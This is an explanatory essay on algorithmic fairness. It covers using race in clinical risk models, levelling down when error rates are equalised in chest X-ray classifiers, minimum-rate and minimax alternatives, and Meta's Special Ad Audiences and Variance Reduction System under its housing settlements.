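Deleting race probably removed information from the cancer models, because most of their other inputs described the tumour and its treatment, which are only weakly related to race. Each model then had to apply one rule to everyone. If the relation between inputs and outcome differs between groups, a single rule will tend to fit the largest group best.

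Suppose a hospital has 800 patients from group A and 200 from group B, and half of each group has some warning sign in the tumour.

| | Group A | Group B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrences with the sign | 80 of 400 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 95 of 500 (19%) |
| Recurrences without the sign | 8 of 400 (2%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| Recurrences missed by the pooled rule | 8 of 88 (9%) | 12 of 27 (44%) | 20 of 115 (17%) |

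A model that uses only the warning sign predicts a 4% risk for everyone without it. That is correct on average and below the 5% cut-off, so all 500 of these patients get light follow-up. But the true risk is 2% in group A and 12% in group B, and the hospital misses nearly half of B's recurrences. A model that also used group membership would send B's 100 patients without the sign for intensive follow-up. This would catch all 12 recurrences among them, but the other 88 would have unnecessary tests.

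Such differences can come from the records rather than from biology. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* makes this argument about family history of colorectal cancer. "No family history" may mean that no relative had the disease, or only that no case is known. If unknown cases are more common among Black patients' relatives, the same entry is weaker evidence of low risk for those patients, and a model needs to know the patient's race to allow for this.

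*Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* fits this account. Its separate models for Black and white patients, which predicted cancers and advanced precancerous growths, shared only two inputs. Family history was an input only in the model for white patients. However, both models explained very little of the variation in who had the disease, so chance may have influenced which inputs they included.

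### Using the attribute only in training

Some methods compromise by using each person's group during training to bring selection rates closer together, but not when the finished model makes decisions. Lipton and colleagues call these methods "disparate learning processes" and show how they can harm the people they are meant to help.

The main example from Lipton and colleagues uses invented hiring data on 2,000 people. The employer had hired on work experience alone, and men averaged about 11 years of it, while women averaged five. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had never influenced hiring. When the researchers applied a published method of this kind, the two hiring rates became almost level. But the model did not take sex as an input, so it raised the women's rate by favouring long hair. Several women with 12 or more years of experience were rejected because their hair was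 short, and some long-haired men with less experience were hired.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale with inputs more realistic than hair length, taken from real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Faculty had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so Lipton and colleagues simulated past bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other inputs, such as country and research interests, predicted sex only slightly better than chance. Even so, the method turned 43 admissions into rejections, and five of those applicants were women whose other characteristics resembled the men's. These women were a small share of the roughly 4,500 test cases, but they would have got in without the fix.

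*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such a model favours applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. This puts women who want to enter machine learning at a disadvantage and may deepen the imbalance the university was trying to correct.

Lipton and colleagues prove that using a separate cut-off for each group is at least as accurate as using a model that is not given group membership. Suppose a university wants to admit a fixed share of men and a fixed share of women. It does this most accurately by ranking the applicants in each group by their probability of being qualified and admitting from the top. A model that is not given applicants' sex must either pick the same people or replace someone with a less promising applicant from the same group. The proof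 assumes that the true probabilities are known, but they are never known exactly.

In the researchers' tests, the method raised the selection ratio for the master's programme from 0.71 to 0.78 but could not raise it further. Separate cut-offs brought the ratio close to 1.0 with less than a 1% loss of accuracy. On two of five public data sets, the method slightly lowered the ratio, which the researchers attributed to its use of approximations.

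Separate cut-offs conflict with the 1991 ban on employers adjusting test results by race or sex. But Lipton and colleagues argue that a model that reconstructs sex from other inputs should be just as legally suspect as one that uses it openly. They also warn that these methods give engineers an incentive to add inputs that predict sex but are irrelevant to the job.

### Objections to keeping race

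The economist Charles Manski has argued that a predictor only has to be associated with the outcome, whatever the reason. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) sets out this position and quotes the reply that race "is not the same as every other covariate", since racism can affect how medicine records and uses race. Khor and colleagues favour including race in their model, but they also describe race as a social construct and its inclusion as a short-term solution. They add that including race is no substitute for tackling the causes of racial disparities, such as unequal access to care.

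The objection is strongest when the outcome is a human decision. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained two models on about 376,000 emergency visits in Boston. Adding race left accuracy unchanged at 76.8%, but lowered the average predicted chance of admission by 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 for white patients. The data recorded doctors' admission decisions. Doctors may have admitted some groups too rarely, in which case including race helps the model reproduce that mistake. Cancer recurrence is a more objective outcome, although Khor and colleagues had to infer it from diagnosis codes and the use of health services.

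US law doesn't ban the use of race in medical formulas outright. A section of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids discrimination through such tools and requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify those that use race. A court in Tennessee struck down some provisions of the wider regulation, but this section was still in the Code in February 2026. It is uncertain how strictly the government will enforce it. Before the compliance deadline in May 2025, the American College of Radiology noted that officials had removed several online guides to the rules.

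### Kidneys, lungs and hearts

Whether removing race from a model helps a group depends partly on how the race term changed that group's predictions. In the cancer model, adding race generally put more minority patients above the cut-off for intensive follow-up. The old formulas for kidney function instead made Black patients' kidneys look healthier, by giving them a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test, age and sex. This could delay their placement on the transplant list.

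The US transplant network banned these formulas in July 2022. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to credit Black patients for the waiting time they had lost, according to SRTR, the national registry of transplant recipients. More than 21,000 people received credit, typically 1.7 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off. This is good evidence that the remedy helped, but the remedy combined removing race with restoring lost waiting time, which a new formula alone would not have done.

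At one transplant centre, only 109 of 274 eligible Black patients received credit for lost waiting time, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. Another 104 lacked the old laboratory results needed to prove their case.

Lung tests compare how much air a person can breathe out with an expected value. Older equations for that value set it lower for Black people, so damaged lungs could appear normal. The American Thoracic Society recommended equations without race in 2023. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* reports that reanalysing one clinic's tests with the new equations gave more abnormal results among Black patients and more normal results among white and Hispanic patients.

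Greater accuracy can also be misleading in lung function testing. In *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025), adding race to a model that included height cut the error in predicting Black people's lung function by 47.4% in British data. The reduction fell to 24.8% once the model also included sitting height, waist size and immigration status, so race was partly a proxy for these. But lung function tests are meant to find disease, and *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* found that race-adjusted equations do not predict clinical events any better.

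The evidence on heart disease is less settled. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced PREVENT, a set of risk equations that omit race. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) found that they performed well across racial and ethnic groups in about 362,000 patients. But *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* (Harris, Bilker and Hennessy, 2026) describes a study of 2.5 million veterans in which PREVENT underestimated risk for Black veterans. Underestimates matter because doctors use these scores to decide who should get preventive drugs. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* reports that replacing the previous equations with PREVENT in one primary care population reduced statin recommendations by about 70%, with some of the largest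 relative reductions among Black patients. However, PREVENT changed much more than the race term, so these results can't be attributed entirely to removing race.

Restoring race might not help much either. When researchers at Duke University added race and social conditions to PREVENT, the results barely changed. Harris and colleagues suggest that part of the error comes from how PREVENT handles deaths from other causes. It combines them into one category, in the proportions found in the population used to build it, where cancer was the main cause. In some populations, overdoses, suicides and injuries cause a larger share of these deaths, and the equations would underestimate heart risk there with or without race. Harris and colleagues have not yet tested this explanation on patient data.

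## Equalising error rates in chest X-ray models

Suppose a model reads chest X-rays and misses disease in 10 of 100 sick patients in group A and 20 of 100 in group B. A developer could close this gap by improving the model for B until it misses only 10, or by making it worse for A until it misses 20. A fairness metric that compares the two miss rates would show no gap either way, but the second fix leaves ten more sick patients in A undiagnosed and doesn't help anyone in B.

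Levelling down is usually an unintended side effect of setting software to make two error rates equal. It is also easy to overlook, because a fairness report often gives only the size of the gap.

### How software ends up levelling down

Some of the fairness methods that act during training add a penalty for differences between groups to the model's measure of error, called the loss. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, give a common version, in which α sets the size of the penalty:

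objective = average loss + α × |loss in A − loss in B|

The effect is easiest to see with two groups of equal size, α = 1, and miss rates instead of losses. A lower objective is better.

| Model | Misses in A | Misses in B | Average | Gap | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10 points | 25 |
| Levelled up | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| Levelled down | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 20 |

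Levelling up gives the best result, but it may be hard to reduce misses in B, perhaps because the developer has few X-rays from that group or because the disease is harder to see in them. Training can always make the model worse for A instead, which still improves the objective from 25 to 20.

The same thing happens at smaller values of α. If A's loss rises a little, the average loss rises by that amount times A's share of the patients, while the penalty falls by that amount times α. Harming A therefore improves the objective whenever α is larger than A's share. If the two groups are the same size, any α above 0.5 is enough.

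Many fairness methods have no explicit penalty of this kind and instead look for the most accurate model among those that treat the groups equally enough. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, point out that requiring equal error rates does not specify how high or low those rates should be. For example, a model that never flags anyone has equal miss rates because it misses every sick patient in both groups.

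A model is nearly as likely to be wrong as right about borderline cases, so changing its answers on those loses little accuracy. The way to equalise miss rates with the least loss of accuracy is therefore to relabel some borderline patients in B from "healthy" to "sick" and some in A from "sick" to "healthy", until the two rates meet somewhere in the middle. Lowering B's miss rate all the way to A's would require changing answers that the model is more confident about, which would reduce accuracy more. The changes in B would help people in B just as much if the software left A's results unchanged.

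An engineer who can't retrain a model can equalise its errors afterwards by overruling some of its answers at random. AI Fairness 360 includes a method of this type, which Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022), in *Cascaded Debiasing*, describe as solving a linear program to find the right probabilities. Each group needs two of them. Write *k* for the chance of keeping a "sick" answer and *c* for the chance of changing a "healthy" answer to "sick". Then

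new true positive rate = *k* × TPR + *c* × (1 − TPR)

new false positive rate = *k* × FPR + *c* × (1 − FPR)

Suppose, as in the opening example, the model flags 90% of sick patients in A and 80% in B, and 10% of healthy patients in each. To reach 90% in B, the software would have to flag, at random, half of the patients in B whom the model had cleared. That would raise B's false positive rate from 10% to 55%. It is far easier to lower A's rate to match B's. With *k* = 0.8875 and *c* = 0.0125, A's true positive rate falls to 80% and its false positive rate stays at 10%. The software discards about one in nine of A's positive findings at random, and B's results do not change. For many ways of weighing the two kinds of error, this is the best solution that satisfies equalised odds.

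An engineer with access to the model's risk scores can do better by lowering the cut-off for B, which flags the cleared patients with the highest scores instead of a random half. But this still causes some extra false alarms in B, and equalised odds also requires the false positive rates to match. The engineer would then have to create extra false alarms in A.

### Tests on chest X-rays

In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) looked for these effects in two large public collections of X-rays, from Boston and Stanford. They trained models to detect a collapsed lung, a fracture or the absence of any finding, and compared nine ways of making the models fairer across race, sex and age.

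Three of the methods had a penalty that the researchers could increase gradually. A large enough penalty eliminated the gaps in true and false positive rates between ethnic groups. But no group's performance improved at any setting, because each rise in the true positive rate came with a rise in the false positive rate. At the settings that achieved equality, calibration worsened and AUC fell sharply. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random sick patient higher than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The overall result was worse than in the opening example, where B stayed the same.

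Zhang and colleagues also tried methods meant to help whichever group had the worst results. None did better than simple balancing, in which the model trains on as many images from small groups as from large ones. The researchers left methods that adjust a finished model's decisions, such as the random overruling described above, for future work.

Some of the gaps may have come from errors in the labels used as correct answers. Software had produced these labels by scanning radiologists' reports for key phrases. When a radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the software had labelled "no finding", only 64.1% of the labels were right. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80, and the models also performed worst for that age group. Equalising error rates on such data partly means equalising how often a model's output matches a faulty label. Zhang and colleagues add that some gaps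 have a medical cause, because older patients often have several conditions at once and their X-rays are harder to read.

Penalties can also fail to close the gap. Cherepanova and colleagues trained models on the Stanford X-rays to detect five conditions, using a penalty meant to equalise AUC between men and women. Large neural networks can almost memorise their training images, so the models were nearly perfect for both sexes in training. The penalty therefore had almost nothing to correct, and the gap reappeared on new images.

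| AUC on new images | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation, no penalty | 0.896 | 0.808 | 0.088 |
| Consolidation, equal-loss penalty | 0.835 | 0.819 | 0.016 |
| Average of five conditions, no penalty | 0.816 | 0.781 | 0.047 |
| Average, equal-loss penalty | 0.847 | 0.843 | 0.028 |
| Average, equalised-odds penalty | 0.786 | 0.761 | 0.087 |
| Average, training for the worse-off sex | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0.049 |

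(The gaps in the last four rows are averages of five separate gaps, so they don't equal the difference between the columns.)

The equalised-odds penalty nearly doubled the average gap and made results worse for both sexes. The equal-loss penalty, the formula given earlier, was the exception. It worked best for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. But most of that improvement was levelling down, as men's AUC fell by 0.061 and women's rose by only 0.011. The same model also had larger differences between age groups than the model without a penalty, a form of the fairness gerrymandering described earlier.

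The age result is suggestive at best. Cherepanova and colleagues show it for only one condition, and their test set had only 234 images, which leaves few in each age group. The averages in the table have the same weakness. They also don't show levelling down in every case, because the equal-loss penalty raised the average AUC for both men and women.

A much larger study found a more favourable result. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods and many settings. With ordinary training, the miss rate for an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some of the fairness methods closed this gap with about the same AUC, both overall and for the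 worst-off group.

This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, even though two researchers worked on both studies. The results may differ partly because Yang and colleagues searched many models for the best combinations of fairness and accuracy. The measures also matter, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. If its scores for one group all shift down by the same amount, the AUC within that group stays the same, even though more of the group's sick patients may now fall below the cut-off. So if a gap closes while AUC holds steady, that is good evidence that the model can still tell sick patients from healthy ones, but not that it still detects disease in every patient it correctly diagnosed before. For the "no finding" task, the fairer models also had lower precision and larger differences in calibration between groups.

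### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

A hospital that buys a model usually has different patients and X-ray machines from the hospital where the developer trained it. Yang and colleagues tested their models on X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness in Boston was a less reliable guide to fairness at other hospitals.

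The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping tested, meaning that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the correlation was positive but weak. The correlations ranged from 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, to −0.50 for detecting collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race together.

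An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), describes how one model became unfair. The researchers trained it on the Stanford X-rays to recognise patients with no disease, and it wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, the rate of wrong clearances rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. An adjustment made at Stanford could not have accounted for this gap, because it appeared only in the Boston data.

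Neural networks can detect a patient's race, sex and age from an X-ray, and may use them as a shortcut when a disease is more common in one group. Yang and colleagues measured how easily they could recover these attributes from a model's internal features. Models that contained less of this information were often the fairest at new hospitals. This pattern doesn't always hold, but a developer could use it to choose between models before sending one to a hospital whose data the developer has never seen.

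Newer research has moved on to foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of images and then adapt to particular tasks. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tests six such models on several groups of patients. It also describes an earlier comparison, on pneumonia, in which training only a simple final layer gave more bias than using the model without further training, while two other adaptation methods gave less. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) also examines how the choice of adaptation method affects bias. Other researchers are still looking for better training methods. *Stride-Net* (2026) proposes separating signs of disease from signs of the patient's group inside the model, and *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) uses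 synthetic X-rays. Adding images has an advantage over a gap penalty because it gives the model more to learn from instead of only restricting its answers.

### Who gains and who loses outside imaging

Levelling down may be less common when a model uses tabular data, such as income and credit history. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied eight fairness methods to data on income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare needs. Considering one protected attribute at a time gave them 256 combinations of method and task. They checked whether each group's results had changed significantly.

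| Share of the 256 combinations | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, advantaged group | 7.4% | 52.0% |
| Selection rate, disadvantaged group | 64.1% | 3.1% |
| True positive rate, advantaged group | 7.4% | 50.8% |
| True positive rate, disadvantaged group | 55.5% | 4.3% |
| False positive rate, advantaged group | 6.6% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate, disadvantaged group | 60.9% | 2.7% |

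Usually the disadvantaged group gained and the advantaged group lost. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern, though the gains and losses were rarely the same size. They suggest that image models differ because they memorise. Image models fit their training data almost perfectly and then do badly on new cases, whereas these models got 9% of their training cases wrong on average and behaved similarly on new ones.

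Some levelling down must still have occurred. Equalised-odds post-processing lowered the advantaged group's true positive rate in 19 of 32 tasks but raised the disadvantaged group's in only 14. So in at least five tasks, qualified people in the advantaged group fared worse without any significant gain for qualified people in the disadvantaged group.

Chen and colleagues count a higher false positive rate as a benefit, because in their data a positive prediction is the favourable outcome. This is debatable for loans and doesn't hold for X-rays, where a healthy patient whom a model flags as sick faces extra scans and worry.

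They also tested a simple way to avoid making the advantaged group worse off. They used the decisions of MirrorFair, the best of the eight methods, only for the disadvantaged group and kept the original model's decisions for everyone else. Compared with the usual version of MirrorFair, this approach did equally well for the disadvantaged group in 31 of 32 tasks, selected a larger share of the advantaged group in 19, and had about the same accuracy in 28. It raised the total share of people selected by 3.3 percentage points over the original model, compared with 2.3 for the usual version.

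Yet this variant scored as less fair on the standard metrics. The difference in selection rates was significantly larger than under the usual version in 16 tasks and smaller in only one. In the X-ray example, suppose the usual method produces 15 misses in each group, while the one-sided variant produces 10 in A and 15 in B. B's patients are equally well off under either method, and the variant gives five more people in A a diagnosis. But a developer who chooses the method with the smaller gap in misses would pick the usual one, which has a gap of zero.

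### Arguments about levelling down

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that fairness research has adopted "strict egalitarianism by default". A strict egalitarian holds that equality is good in itself, regardless of its effect on people's welfare. They believe most researchers never chose this position but ended up with it because a gap is easy to measure.

Their main objection is that a diagnosis is valuable whoever receives it. If a model already finds as much disease in Black patients as it can without too many false alarms, making it miss more disease in white patients benefits nobody. This argument draws on the "levelling down objection", long debated in philosophy, which holds that a change can't be an improvement if it makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

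Mittelstadt and colleagues also object to the message that levelling down sends. When a court order required Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them instead, leaving Black and white residents equally without public pools. The Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Mittelstadt and colleagues think such cases show a preference for losing a benefit over sharing it. The comparison is weaker for X-ray models because Jackson's officials knew what they were doing, whereas most developers who level down don't realise it, as the paper acknowledges. The extra missed diagnoses are a stronger reason to object than the message.

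They set out several replies to their own argument, including that equality matters in itself. Some researchers have defended equal error rates by arguing that nobody deserves a higher chance of error than anyone else. In the X-ray case, this is a good reason to reduce errors in group B but a poor reason to discard correct findings in group A. Most egalitarians value welfare as well as equality, so they can say that 20 misses in each group is better in one respect than 10 in A and 20 in B, and still reject it because ten more people go undiagnosed.

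Another reply is that some goods are scarce, so one group can gain only if another gives something up. A college that can't raise funding for women's sport to the level of its men's football team would have to cut the football budget to make them equal. Accurate X-ray readings are not scarce in this way, because diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent a correct diagnosis for another. But follow-up can be scarce. A hospital with a fixed number of CT scans may have to move some from A to B to find more disease in B. Mittelstadt and colleagues would not call this levelling down, since B gains from A's loss. But the randomised method cancels correct findings in A without giving the scans to anyone in B.

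Levelling down can also be used to apply pressure. During a legal dispute over same-sex marriage, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to any couple until the courts settled it. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could similarly make a model worse for the advantaged group, so that nobody can sell it until it works for everyone. This would be dangerous if a hospital used such an X-ray model anyway, because a patient with a collapsed lung may not be able to wait the way a couple can wait to marry. Refusing to release the model would apply the same pressure without giving sick people a false all-clear.

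### Setting a minimum for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the requirement of equal true positive rates with a "minimum rate constraint". For example, a hospital could require the model to find at least 90% of disease cases in every group. In the opening example, group A already meets this requirement, so lowering A's rate doesn't help, and the developer has to get the model to find ten more cases in group B.

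They demonstrated the idea on census data by adjusting the cut-off for each group. When they raised the minimum selection rate, women's rate rose until it reached men's, then both rose together. When they required equal selection rates instead, men's rate fell. These results are for the training data, so they show how the method behaves but not how well it would work on new cases.

In medicine, the main drawback of setting a minimum detection rate is more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people in group B have an X-ray and 100 of them are sick. To find 90 cases instead of 80, the hospital lowers the cut-off, and the false positive rate rises from 10% to 20%. The hospital diagnoses ten more sick people, but 90 more healthy people have follow-up tests. This is probably worth it for a collapsed lung, but may not be for a minor condition that a doctor would find later anyway.

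Zhang and colleagues favour a related target, often called minimax fairness. The developer chooses the model whose worst group has the lowest possible error:

minimise the larger of (error in A, error in B)

This neither rewards nor penalises levelling down. In the opening example, the worst group's miss rate is 20% both before and after the developer makes the model worse for A. Zhang and colleagues therefore also recommend a model in which no group could do better without another doing worse. That rules out levelling down, because A could go back to 10 misses without making the model worse for B.

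Whether a method looks successful can depend on whether the aim is to narrow the gap between groups or to improve results for the worse-off group. Cherepanova and colleagues concluded that training for the worse-off sex did not improve fairness, since the average gap barely moved, from 0.047 to 0.049. But the average AUC rose from 0.816 to 0.840 for men and from 0.781 to 0.840 for women. The gain is uncertain because there were only 234 test images, but if it is real, the training helped both sexes even though it did not narrow the average gap. Zhang and colleagues' results are less encouraging, since none of their worst-group methods beat simple balancing.

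People who value equality can object that a minimum permits large gaps above it. If the minimum is 90%, a model that finds 99% of disease in A and 90% in B passes. Someone also has to choose the minimum, and one that is too low changes nothing. At 80%, both the original model and the levelled-down one pass.

A model can meet a minimum detection rate by flagging everyone, so a hospital would also need to limit false alarms. If no cut-off meets both limits for B, the hospital would need a model trained on more or better-labelled X-rays from B, or a radiologist who reads those patients' X-rays without relying on the model.

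## Meta's two repairs to its advertising system

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has repaired its advertising system twice under legal settlements. It first deleted demographic inputs, and later adjusted the results toward a target. Both repairs apply to ads for housing, jobs and credit, where US law forbids discrimination.

Who sees an ad on Facebook is decided in two steps. The advertiser first chooses who is eligible to see it, which is called targeting. Meta's software then picks which of those people see the ad, partly by predicting who will respond to it. This second step, called delivery, can skew an ad's audience even when the targeting is neutral. Meta's first repair dealt only with targeting.

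### Special Ad Audiences

In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents exclude protected groups from housing ads. When they settled a year later, Facebook agreed to change a targeting tool called Lookalike Audiences. An advertiser gives this tool a list of people, such as its customers, and the tool finds similar users. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook replaced it with Special Ad Audiences, which still matched people by their online behaviour but ignored profile fields such as age, gender, religious views and postcode.

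Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether the new audiences were less skewed. They built lists of 10,000 people from New York's public voter records, varying the share of men from none to all. They used each tool to create an audience from each list, showed both audiences the same ad for Google's search engine, and took the gender breakdown from Facebook's reports. With an all-female list, the Lookalike ad went to 96.1% women and the Special Ad version to 91.2%. Results for age were also close. From lists of people aged 18 to 24, both tools produced audiences with an average age of about 22.

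Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers estimated it from North Carolina's voter records, which include race. They created audiences from 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters, then checked how many people from much larger lists of Black and white voters were in each audience. They measured this with the estimate of potential reach that Facebook shows advertisers. For example, if excluding the large list of white voters lowers the estimate by 37,000, about 37,000 of those voters are in the audience.

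| Audience built from | Tool | Black voters included | White voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| 10,000 Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| 10,000 white voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 white voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this table, the Special Ad audiences are, if anything, more skewed than the Lookalike audiences. The one built from Black voters included Black voters at 5.1 times the rate of white voters, compared with 3.8 times for its Lookalike counterpart. But when the researchers repeated the test with 20 samples of each race, the Special Ad audiences were slightly less skewed. Most people in these audiences did not appear in the voter records, so the researchers describe the evidence on race as suggestive.

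They also used the tool as an employer might, to find people similar to its current staff. They generated every address with two to five letters before "@fb.com", about 12.4 million, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users, presumably its own employees. When they aimed a job ad at people similar to these users, the audience was 88% men, compared with 54% when the list came from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the audience for the ad based on the "@fb.com" list. An employer could choose this tool because it ignored age and gender and still advertise mainly to young men.

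Sapiezynski and colleagues did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. The tool ignored the fields it was supposed to, but online behaviour contains much of the same information, just as other inputs can reveal a patient's race. Even a perfect targeting tool would not have changed how Facebook chose which people in an audience saw an ad. The researchers aimed two job ads at the same Special Ad audience, which they expected to be roughly balanced by gender. Of the people shown the ad for supermarket jobs, 72% were women, while 66% of those shown the ad for artificial intelligence jobs were men.

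### The 2022 settlement

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and announced a settlement the same day. The complaint covered Meta's targeting options, its Special Ad Audience tool and its ad delivery. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Act allowed. It also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to correct skewed delivery. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), if the two sides could not agree on numerical targets, the deal would lapse and the government could go back to court. They agreed on targets in January 2023.

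Meta came close to conceding the government's point about delivery when it introduced the VRS. It acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect which demographic groups see an ad, even if the advertiser can't target by age or gender (Meta, 2023).

"Variance" has a special meaning here, different from the one in statistics. It compares two breakdowns of impressions, where an impression is one showing of an ad to one person. The first breakdown is for the eligible audience, which consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Meta weights these people by how many ads they saw, so heavy users count for more. The second breakdown is for the impressions of the ad itself. Then

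variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but 40% of an ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%, so one impression in ten would have to move from women to men for the shares to match. For race, Meta uses four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else.

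This measure can miss the complete exclusion of a small group. Suppose an eligible audience is 8% Black, 12% Hispanic, 70% white and 10% other, and all the impressions that should have gone to Black users go to white users. The variance is ½ × (8 + 0 + 8 + 0), or 8%, which is within the settlement's looser limit of 10%.

### How the system works

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It doesn't keep data on their race, so it estimates race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with where they live. For example, suppose 40% of people with a user's surname are Black, so the odds that the user is Black are 40 to 60. If Black people are three times as likely as others to live in the user's postcode, the odds become 120 to 60, a probability of 67%. Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability reaches 50%. It adds random noise to the totals to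 protect privacy.

After enough people have seen an ad, the VRS measures the variance and begins to change the ad's bids. Whenever Meta has a space to fill, it holds an auction among the ads that could appear there. The winner is the ad with the highest total value:

total value = bid × estimated chance of a response + quality score

The VRS multiplies the bid by a number that can raise or lower it. Suppose an ad has a bid of 10, a 2% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.05. Its total value is 0.25, so it loses to a rival with 0.30. If the VRS multiplies the bid by 1.5, the total value rises to 0.35 and the ad wins.

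A machine-learning model determines whether to raise or lower each bid based on two inputs, the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the person who might see the ad. The summary does not explicitly include the person's race or sex. Meta usually sets bids on the advertiser's behalf, within a fixed budget, and does not tell the advertiser what the VRS changed.

### Targets and compliance reports

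The targets set the share of housing ads that had to stay within each variance limit. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent, checked the results every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024, when Meta exceeded all eight targets.

| Share of housing ads within the limit | Target, at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
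|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse calculated these results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but is little evidence that the totals were right. Guidehouse also tested the calculation process on invented data and found that the results were sensitive to the 50% cut-off for assigning race, but it accepted the cut-off as standard practice. In the real data, some samples of the eligible audience were too small and some impressions were missing from the calculation. Guidehouse concluded that these problems together could not have made Meta miss a target.

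In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), then Meta's vice president of civil rights, presents the reviewer's findings as evidence of progress towards fairer advertising. He accepts that methods for algorithmic fairness are still developing, but argues that Meta could not wait for a consensus before acting.

### Gaps in the settlement

The targets don't measure how many people see an ad. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) give the example of an ad for a home that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible audience is evenly split between men and women, the variance is zero, although 100 men and only one woman have learned about the home. They recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad.

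Meta could also meet the targets while neglecting its largest campaigns, because an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. The settlement allowed 19% of housing ads with over 1,000 impressions to exceed the 10% limit for race. Imana and colleagues examined the possible effect using about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes spending and audience figures. If the largest 19% of these ads were exempt, they would account for 78.9% of the sample's impressions, compared with 19% if the exempt ads were chosen at random.

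There is no evidence that Meta did this, and housing ads may not vary in size as much as political ads do. In Guidehouse's figures, ads with over 1,000 impressions met the limits more often than the wider group that included smaller ads. But ads with over 1,000 impressions can still be very small campaigns (Imana and colleagues got about 1,500 impressions for $20), so the figures don't show how Meta treated the largest advertisers. Imana and colleagues suggest separate targets for ads of different sizes.

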